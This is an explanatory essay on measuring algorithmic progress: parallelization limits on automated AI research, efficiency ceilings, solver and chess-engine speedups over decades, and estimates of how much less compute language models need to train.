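A λ below 1 allows for some duplicated work, but it still implies that adding enough researchers could speed up progress without limit. With λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 32 times faster, and a further thousandfold increase would make it about 32 times faster again.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. In his example, a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

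Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. The first is that some experiments consist of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Ten week-long experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten weeks, however many machines a company has. Faster chips would shorten the sequence, but a company with fixed hardware does not get them. The second reason is the difficulty of coordination, since a million automated researchers need a million useful things to do and must learn from each other's results and combine their work.

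The limit on parallel work can rise. Trammell calls whatever raises it "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents that share a project. Effective research input is the smaller of the available labour and the amount of labour that can work in parallel. How doubling times change depends on how quickly the limit rises as software improves. The table uses the values from the earlier example (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) and the assumption that the limit always binds unless it rises at least as fast as the labour supply.

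| Rise in the limit with each doubling of software | Next doubling time, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 76% as long |
| 1.8 times | 88% as long |
| 1.65 times | The same |
| 1.4 times | 26% longer |

The first three rows correspond to the three cases Trammell describes. If the limit keeps up with the labour supply, the simple model's result stands. If the limit rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough for exponential growth, automation can increase the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

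An estimate of r above 1 therefore doesn't establish that research would accelerate on fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1 still rules it out. Trammell thinks past data are little help in finding the limit on parallel work, because a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing up the work. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents start to duplicate work.

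Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experiment records. Trammell accepts that this could cause a large jump in the limit when AI takes over the research, but a single jump does not keep the limit rising. He also lists benefits that do not depend on the number of researchers. Individual AI systems can become more intelligent, and developers could eventually make them think in more varied ways than a human team does. Today they are much less varied than a human team, so a thousand copies tend to make the same mistakes.

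Lambert is more pessimistic. He expects that adding compute and agents to a problem will bring more loss and repetition, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. If the level of software grew linearly, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Lambert bases this forecast on his experience of how companies build models and does not estimate how large the losses would be. The forecast also depends on how ability is measured. Ord notes that the same progress can be exponential on one reasonable measure and linear on another, because the second is the logarithm of the first.

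### Ceilings and a falling r

Every calculation needs at least some computation, so researchers cannot keep halving the amount a task needs forever. Eventually r has to fall below 1, and the path of progress depends on when and how suddenly that happens.

Suppose r starts at 1.39 and falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling, as in the simulation by Davidson and Houlden. They place the ceiling about 20 to 53 doublings away. The table compares two ceilings in or near that range with the case in which r never falls. In all three cases, λ is 1.40 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

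| Distance to the ceiling | Time for nine doublings | Shortest doubling time | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 17.3 months | Keeps shrinking | No limit |
| 50 doublings | 19.2 months | 19 days (15th doubling) | 7.3 times |
| 20 doublings | 25.8 months | 2.2 months (6th doubling) | 2.0 times |

With the near ceiling, progress never gets much faster than twice its starting pace. Even with the distant ceiling, at about 10^15 times the starting efficiency, progress never reaches the tenfold speed-up that the simple model predicts after 17 months. In both cases, doubling times start to lengthen when r falls below 1, a little over a quarter of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings.

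The total improvement can still be large. With the distant ceiling, software becomes 512 times better in 19.2 months, only about two months later than with no ceiling. If the ceiling is far away, a falling r has little effect on the first few years' worth of progress but a large effect on how extreme the acceleration gets.

The steady decline in r is a guess. Ord describes a different way growth could slow near a ceiling, based on the logistic equation that biologists use for a population running out of space. Under that equation, a population only three doublings short of its maximum still grows at seven-eighths of its full rate. If research behaves similarly, doubling times could keep shrinking until software is close to its ceiling and then lengthen abruptly.

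The relevant ceiling may also be lower than the physical limits of computation. Ord distinguishes the best possible algorithm from the best possible neural network, which might be far less efficient. Training data may lack information an AI system needs in some fields, and a system might get stuck early because of flaws it started with. Chan and colleagues reply that AI research is better placed than most fields to overcome a shortage of data, because AI agents can test a change and quickly see whether it worked. They expect progress in biology to rely more on results from the physical world, which are slow and expensive to get.

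Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. He still counts a measured return above 1 as some evidence for acceleration. He recommends also tracking how the return has been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

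## Old and new programs on the same computers: linear programming and chess engines

Some of the longest records of algorithmic progress come from old programs that still run on new computers. Running one on a new machine lets a tester separate the gains due to better methods from those due to better hardware. Suppose a scheduling problem takes the following times.

| | Machine from 2000 | Machine from 2020 |
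|---|---|---|
| Program from 2000 | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Program from 2020 | 20 seconds | 1 second |

The new program on the new machine is 1,000 times as fast as the old program on the old machine. The new machine runs either program 20 times as fast as the old machine does, and on either machine the new program is 50 times as fast as the old one.

In practice, a new program's speedup can depend on the machine, so software and hardware gains don't always simply multiply. If the new program needed 100 seconds on the old machine instead of 20, it would be 10 times as fast as the old program there, but still 50 times as fast on the new machine. Part of its lead on the new machine would then come from features that suit bigger computers, such as tables too large for the old machine's memory.

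One experiment of this kind used SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two pairings solved a similar number of problems.

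### Linear programs from 1988 to 2004

A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, where every cost and every limit is proportional to the quantities involved. An early example was finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number rule. If the answer has a fraction where a whole number is required, the solver splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again. It may solve hundreds of thousands of linear programs before it finishes.

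The best-known figure in this field comes from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), which reports that between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made CPLEX, the commercial solver he created, about 3,300 times as fast on linear programs. Better machines added a factor of about 1,600. Algorithms alone would have doubled the solver's speed every 16 months, and hardware alone every 18 months.

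Bixby's table gives the machine gain as 2,000 in one place, but this must be a misprint, because the total next to it, 5,280,000, is the algorithmic gain of 3,300 times a machine gain of 1,600. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby, 2002), an earlier version of the study, put each gain at about a factor of 1,000.

The 3,300-fold figure compares the primal simplex method with the best of three methods, according to Bixby's (2022) lecture slides, *Linear Programming*. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan is at one of its corners. Two of the methods, primal and dual simplex, move from corner to corner, while the third, the barrier method, moves through the interior. Bixby ran all three on each model and counted only the fastest. A user who doesn't know which method will be fastest could run all three at once and stop when one finishes, which takes at most three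 times the computation. Allowing for that extra computation, the gain is at least 1,100-fold.

The starting point may also exaggerate the gain. CPLEX grew out of a code that Bixby began writing for his classes in 1983, when solvers for personal computers were far behind those for mainframes. He describes a mid-1980s comparison in which LINDO, a solver for personal computers, took about 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe solver. The mainframe was only about 15 times as fast, which leaves an 11-fold gap in software. If the first CPLEX was similarly far behind, some of its later gain was catching up. Dividing out both the 11-fold gap and the factor of three still leaves a 100-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling every 2.4 years.

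Gains on single models can be much larger than the average. Bixby reran old versions of CPLEX on one 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, using a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, a 43,500-fold gain over the 1988 version. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, discusses what appears to be the same model and thinks it was very likely chosen to show a large speed-up.

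### Linear programs since 2001

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of the later period. For each problem, it compares the fastest result from three commercial solvers released between 2000 and 2003 with the fastest from five solvers released between 2017 and 2020, all run on the same modern computer. Among problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, the newer solvers were on average about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs.

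Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain separately, using a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed in 20 years. They ran it on 16 problems, which took an average of 1,146 seconds on an old Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern Intel i7, hence their 20-fold figure for hardware. With every core of the i7 busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, so the gain was about half as large. No current solver runs on the old 32-bit machines, so they could not measure that combination.

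Over 20 years, these gains amount to a doubling every 6.3 years for linear programs, 3.5 years for mixed-integer programs and 4.6 years for hardware. The table compares the figures for linear programs.

| Period | Comparison | Algorithmic gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | CPLEX, primal simplex against the best of three methods | 3,300 times | 1.4 years |
| 2004 to about 2015 | Bixby's assessment | Nothing significant | – |
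| About 2015–2022 | Bixby's assessment, simplex methods on large models | About 3 times | 4.4 years |
| About 2001–2020 | Best of several solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 9 times | 6.3 years |

The doubling time for linear programs therefore seems to have lengthened considerably. Different test sets could explain some of the gap between 1.4 and 6.3 years, but even the harsh correction to Bixby's figure gives only 2.4 years. Omitting newly solvable problems matters little here, because the old solvers eventually finished every linear program the new ones could solve, given enough memory. Bixby also reports a decade without significant progress in his own field, and as a founder of two solver companies he had a strong incentive to report any gains.

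Even the slower figure may overstate algorithmic progress. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. They kept whichever run was faster, so some of the 9-fold gain comes from the extra cores. They also expect that their choice of linear programs favoured the new solvers, since people collect problems that existing solvers find hard.

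Progress could also speed up, however, and the fastest on record came just after experts had judged the subject mature. Bixby recalls that by the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work, people in the field thought the simplex method had little room left for improvement. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new approach that led to the barrier methods, and competition from them prompted new work on simplex.

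### Mixed-integer programs

For mixed-integer programs, the measured improvement depends heavily on how the tester averages the results. The table shows six comparisons, all meant to exclude hardware gains.

| Comparison | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, one version at a time (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,000 times | 1.1 years |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, first against last (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68 times | 2.6 years |
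| CPLEX 5 to 8 (Bixby and others) | 1997–2002 | 12 times | 1.4 years |
| CPLEX 8 to 12.5 (Achterberg and Wunderling) | 2002–2012 | 4.7 times | 4.5 years |
| Gurobi 1 to 5 (Bixby) | 2009–2012 | 16 times | 9 months |
| Best of several solvers (Koch and colleagues) | About 2001–2020 | 50 times | 3.5 years |

The first two rows cover the same two versions of CPLEX, yet one gain is more than 400 times the other. In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions on 1,892 models, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. He compared each version with the next, averaged the speed-ups for each pair, and multiplied the averages. Lodi, whose result Koch and colleagues report, compared the first version directly with the last on a similar number of models.

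If both methods had used one fixed set of models and the same time limit, they would have given exactly the same answer, because the intermediate versions cancel out. But at each step Bixby left out the models that neither version could solve, so his product assumes that progress on those models was as fast as on the others. A direct comparison errs in the opposite direction, because it counts a model that would have taken the old version ten years as if it took 30,000 seconds. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of the models within that limit, while version 11 solved 67%, so the comparison cuts off most of the old version's times. The true speed-up on a fixed set of models is probably between 68 and 29,000.

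Much of the literature on AI forecasting uses the larger number. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* joins Bixby's CPLEX and Gurobi results into a single trend in which speed doubles every 13 months for 21 years. It calls the estimate conservative because the time limit makes weak solvers look faster than they are. This is correct, but the paper does not address the models dropped at each step. Statisticians have repeated similar totals. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) gives a 580,000-fold speedup for 1991 to 2013, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015. At the average pace of the 1991 to 2015 record, speed would increase about 80,000-fold in 20 years, whereas Koch and colleagues found a 50-fold increase.

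It is harder to tell whether progress slowed here than for linear programs. The two CPLEX comparisons in the middle of the table, 1997 to 2002 and 2002 to 2012, suggest that the doubling time roughly tripled. They suggest the same for hard models alone, with a 528-fold gain from 1997 to 2002 on models that took the older version more than 27 hours, and a gain of at most about 79-fold over the next ten years on models that challenged version 8. Gurobi's figures suggest otherwise, with a 16-fold gain in three years, but they come from the company that sells the solver.

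The earlier period also includes an exceptional release, CPLEX 6.5 in 1998, which was more than ten times as fast as the version before it. Bixby explains that researchers had spent some 30 years developing theory for mixed-integer programs, while commercial solvers kept using methods from the 1970s. His team then set out to add as many of the neglected ideas as possible, including cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. A backlog like that can be used only once, so a slowdown afterwards is weak evidence of how quickly new ideas were getting harder to find.

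### Problems that old programs cannot solve

Koch and colleagues could calculate a speed-up for only 105 of their 339 mixed-integer problems. The rest included 149 of the 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark. None of the old solvers could finish any of these 149 in a day, even on the modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. The 50-fold figure excludes these problems, where Koch and colleagues see the most impressive progress.

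There is no neutral way to include problems the old solver could not solve. A tester could count each one as if the solver had finished at the time limit, but the result then depends on the limit. The average speed-up on MIPLIB 2017 is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some benchmarks penalise failures by counting each one as a multiple of the limit. With a multiple of 100 and a 24-hour limit, the speed-up becomes 8,125. Over 20 years, these figures give doubling times of 3.8, 2.4 and 1.5 years for the same programs and problems.

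More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much. Koch and colleagues found that raising the time limit from two hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more problems. Better methods added more than ten times as many. Extra time helps so little because a mixed-integer search can grow explosively. On one problem, better methods cut the number of subproblems examined from 687,056 with an old solver to 915 with a new one.

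SAT solvers have also improved faster on harder problems. Grace compared SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, the first two of which used the same machines and the last similar ones. Solution times fell by about 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. A benchmark of hard problems will therefore show faster progress than one of easy problems, even for the same solvers.

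The same bias applies over time. According to Koch and colleagues, a new method typically first makes a mixed-integer problem solvable. Better methods and hardware then steadily cut the solution time, and once the problem is easy, any further speed-up comes mostly from hardware. Progress on a fixed set of old problems will therefore slow even if researchers are as productive as ever, because they have moved on to harder problems. Replacing the old problems avoids this, but then the record no longer tracks progress on the same set.

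Koch and colleagues also see some signs of real slowing. They write that each new idea helps an ever smaller subset of problems, but they found that solvers were still improving significantly with every release.

### Converting chess ratings into computation

Chess has a single measure of performance that reaches back to the 1960s. The Elo system gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated d points above the other, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

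1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 3,000 is not twice as good as a rating of 1,500.

A rating gain can be expressed as a saving in computation by dividing it by the number of points an engine gains when its computation per move doubles. The result is the equivalent number of doublings. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, gained about 700 points in roughly eight years on constant hardware, according to its developers' tests. The table converts that gain into computation under three assumptions about the points gained per doubling.

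| Points per doubling of computation | Doublings in 700 points | Equivalent gain in computation | Doubling time over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1,000 times | 9.6 months |
| 50 | 14 | 16,000 times | 6.9 months |
| 30 | 23 | 10 million times | 4.1 months |

All three values are plausible. Grace cites tests from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his engine Belle against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Since an extra level requires about six times the speed, doubling the speed was worth about 77 points. The gains were smaller above 2,000. When a Swedish ratings list moved to faster computers in 2008, engines gained 120 points on average. After subtracting the likely effects of extra processor cores and a 64-bit system, Grace attributes only 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed.

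The 700-point figure is also uncertain. Developers usually test a new version against an older one, which exaggerates the difference. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 631 points from version 3 to version 13, while a list that rates many engines against each other showed a gain of 379.

Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for perhaps half of this, though the estimates were very noisy. One older study attributed all progress between 1978 and 1989 to hardware, which Grace considers implausible.

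Software efficiency can improve at an accelerating rate even when Elo ratings rise steadily, if doubling computation adds fewer points over time. If software contributed 25 points every year, that was equivalent to doubling efficiency every 3.1 years when a doubling of computation added 77 points, and every 1.2 years when it added only 30.

Grace suggests using the same measure for outputs as for inputs when judging whether self-improvement would accelerate. If the input is computation, efficiency is a better measure of output than Elo. But in chess, the conversion between efficiency and Elo changes so much that it largely determines the shape of the curve.

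### Matching old and new engines

A direct match avoids the conversion. The tester gives one engine more computation or the other less until they are equally strong. In 2021, one AI researcher offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment with two such matches:

- In one, the old engine runs at a speed typical of its own time, and the tester slows the new engine until it is no better. The ratio of their computation shows how far methods have improved at the level of play for which programmers wrote the old engine.
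- In the other, the new engine runs at a modern speed, and the tester gives the old engine extra computation until it keeps up. This ratio also includes the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers.

If the new engine can match the old one with only 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one, then methods have improved 100-fold in absolute terms and adaptation accounts for another factor of 100.

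A volunteer ran several similar experiments the same year. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while examining about 1/27 as many positions, though this result rests on only ten games. The two ratios are close, so adaptation to bigger computers seems to have contributed little to the improvement over those eight years, at least in the very fast games the volunteer tested. A factor of 32 is five doublings, or one every 1.6 years, which is much slower than the rate in any row of the table based on 700 points.

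The volunteer got a different result with an older engine, matching Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, with equal computation on modern hardware. In 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 rating points behind. Modern hardware gave Rebel about 200 times as much computation as a 1994 Pentium but raised its rating by only 274 points, or about 36 points per doubling.

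The two engines were roughly equal when Stockfish 13 examined about 800 times fewer positions per move than Rebel. Nobody tested how much more computation Rebel would need to match Stockfish at full strength. If every further doubling still gave Rebel 36 points, it would need about 26 more doublings, or some 70 million times as much computation. The real number would probably be higher, because the points gained per doubling tend to fall.

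| Engines | Adjustment | Ratio of computation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 (8 years) | New engine slowed | 27 times | 1.7 years |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 (8 years) | Old engine given more | 32 times | 1.6 years |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 (about 25 years) | New engine slowed | 800 times | 2.6 years |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 (about 25 years) | Old engine given more (extrapolated) | 70 million times | 1 year |

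The same pair of engines gives a doubling time of about one year or 2.6 years, depending on which figure is used. The 800-fold figure better measures how much computation new methods save on a task that was already feasible, though it isn't quite what the prize called for, because Rebel ran at modern speed. The 70-million-fold figure mostly reflects how little Rebel gains from extra computation, much as the old solvers gained little from extra hours on hard mixed-integer problems.

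The split between hardware and methods also changes with the length of the period. In the Rebel comparison, hardware explains about 23% of the rise in rating. Over the eight years between the Stockfish versions, it explains 30% to 50%, depending on the ratings used. Extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains to an old engine, so hardware's share falls as the gap between the engines widens, even if methods improve at a constant rate.

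### Gains that need new hardware

Adaptation matters for compounding because its gains depend on new machines. Programmers who adapt a solver to eight cores or a larger memory get a benefit that was not available on older computers with one core or less memory. If the stock of hardware were fixed, they could finish adapting their programs to the machines they have, but then gains of this kind would end.

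In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, the chips that also train most AI systems. These chips work best on tables with few zeros, but the tables in a typical linear program are almost all zeros. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reported further speed-ups from a linear-programming solver written for graphics processors. Its methods count as algorithmic progress, but they would have been of little use on the computers of 2001.

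New hardware also changes which ideas researchers can test. Bixby writes that when solver developers adopted IBM 360 computers around 1970, they could try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. The best solvers of the 1960s kept their data on tape, which forced them to search in an inefficient order. When old and new solvers are rerun on a modern computer, the gains from the newer methods count entirely as software progress.

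Since version 12, Stockfish has by default used a small neural network to evaluate positions. A match on equal hardware controls for the computation each engine uses during the game, but not for the computation used to train the network. Some of the gain from version 3 to version 13 therefore came from computation done before the match.

### The missing count of researchers

Even on the more cautious measures, better methods made solvers and chess engines about 9 to 800 times as efficient over 16 to 25 years. These records are much weaker evidence about r, which also depends on how fast research effort grew. Suppose the 13-month doubling time for mixed-integer programs is correct. If the number of researchers stayed constant, improvements did not get harder to find. If that number doubled every 13 months, r is 1, and if it doubled every six and a half months, r is 0.5.

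The number of researchers did change. Bixby could not get funding for research on linear-programming software in 1987 and 1988, so he founded a company with one partner. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo since 2019, some of which now rank among the fastest. The number of companies does not show how many people worked on the methods, though, and the newcomers could learn from decades of published research.

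Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Grace notes that even when one person writes an engine, it is unclear how much time they spend on it or how many of the ideas are their own. Robert Houdart wrote Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, by himself, but said it would not have been nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source engines. Estimates of r for solvers and for Stockfish depend on how researchers count such contributions. The research behind CPLEX's tenfold jump in 1998 is even harder to measure, because counting the people who worked on the program that year would leave out three decades of academic research.

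## How much less computation it takes to train a neural network

The neural network in Stockfish needed computation before any match began. For a language model, that cost is enormous.

Researchers measure how much training computation better methods save in two ways. They can train networks with old and new methods until both reach the same score, then count the operations each needed. They can also collect published results and fit a statistical model that separates the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods. Retraining is a controlled comparison, but it covers only the methods somebody has tested. Published results cover far more systems, but developers often keep their training compute secret, and two published models usually differ in many ways.

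Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train a network to match the score of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for programs that label photographs. By 2019, it took 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated faster progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their estimate as 0.4 powers of ten a year. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, with an 80% interval of about 5 to 15 months.

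*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the statistical approach to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold.

### Estimates for recent language models

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one capability score. They then assumed that

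capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much. By this measure, efficiency improves about 6-fold a year.

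The figure depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The first two families imply gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Extra computation seems to have helped that family less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Using the same formula, Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain would have been about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute had not grown. Their estimate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test.

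The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracks how the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. Repeating this for a dozen scores gave a median reduction of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 57-fold. MIRI's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

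| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language-model pre-training | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable language models | 6 times | 4.6 months |
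| MIRI | Catching up with earlier language models | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

The table's rows measure different things, and those differences alone could explain why the table, read from top to bottom, looks like the path with shrinking doubling times.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measures how quickly developers catch up with a score that someone has already reached, while Ho and colleagues follow the best models, whose scores keep rising. Catching up is easier because developers know that the score is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an old level of capability without raising the level that a developer's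 largest training run can reach. A company that wants better automated researchers on fixed hardware has to raise that level.

MIRI sees no good reason to leave out distilled models, since developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Including them is reasonable if the question is how quickly other developers can copy a capability.

The estimate also depends heavily on which score is chosen. MIRI's full results range from 2-fold a year for a score of 50 to 30,000-fold for a score of 45. The trend line for 45 begins with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less about a week later, which is too short a time for training methods to have improved that much. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound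 to about 240 million-fold in a year.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that MIRI's result depended largely on a couple of inefficient models. When MIRI removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection, but he still thinks the method overestimates catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Their forecasts for the following year were similar, at about 13-fold for Shah and 20-fold for MIRI.

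Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. MIRI compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run, and a company with fixed hardware could run fewer copies of it.

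Statistical estimates also have trouble separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, because the two came at the same time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found that larger datasets had a much smaller benefit in published models than in experiments that kept the methods fixed. A statistical model that underestimates the benefit of scale will overestimate the benefit of better methods. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that this overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine, which would change a doubling time of eight months to six years. The estimates could instead understate progress if the companies with the most data also have the best methods.

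Anson Ho, the *Rosetta Stone* paper's lead author, writes in an article for Epoch AI that his best guess is a gain of about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

### Taking modern methods out one at a time

A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little language models have changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came out almost six years later and whose design is not very different. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

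Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing improvements by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They then ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

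| Modern component | Alternative | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

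The savings from separate components do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built an early-style transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate savings would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern network than it did alongside the components it was designed for, so testing one at a time overstates how much extra computation it requires.

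They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which many language models used before the transformer arrived in 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other improvements from earlier research:

- Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, save a factor of about 2.
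- Better training data saves a factor of up to about 3.
- Better ways of splitting text into pieces save a factor of about 1.6.

Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

### An advantage that grows with scale

The small experiments miss most of the gain if new methods help more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters, and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss because they estimated that this much comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for transformers.

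The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. If the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. The table shows the approximate number of operations on each fitted curve at two levels of loss.

| Loss | Transformer | LSTM | Transformer's advantage |
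|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.2 × 10^15 operations | 1 × 10^16 operations | 7.9 times |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 operations | 1 × 10^18 operations | 29 times |

Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to transformers when it has only enough compute for the smaller training run. The switch raises its efficiency 7.9-fold, and the gain stays at that level if the company never gets more compute. If its training compute later grows 28-fold, the gain from the same switch rises to 29-fold. The company would then measure a further 3.7-fold gain in efficiency, even though its researchers had found nothing new.

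Gundlach and colleagues identify a second change of this kind. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger network and more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should use more data than they would under the old rule. The old rule wastes more compute as runs get larger, and by 2023 the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This number comes from formulas, not experiments, and is based on the assumption that developers followed each rule.

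Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of a typical notable training run in 2023, the results are as follows.

| Improvement | Saving |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| New rule for dividing compute | 3.7 times |
| Mixture-of-experts and other changes to the transformer | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but much closer to it than the small-scale result is. Measured in doublings, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text and many small improvements could explain the gap.

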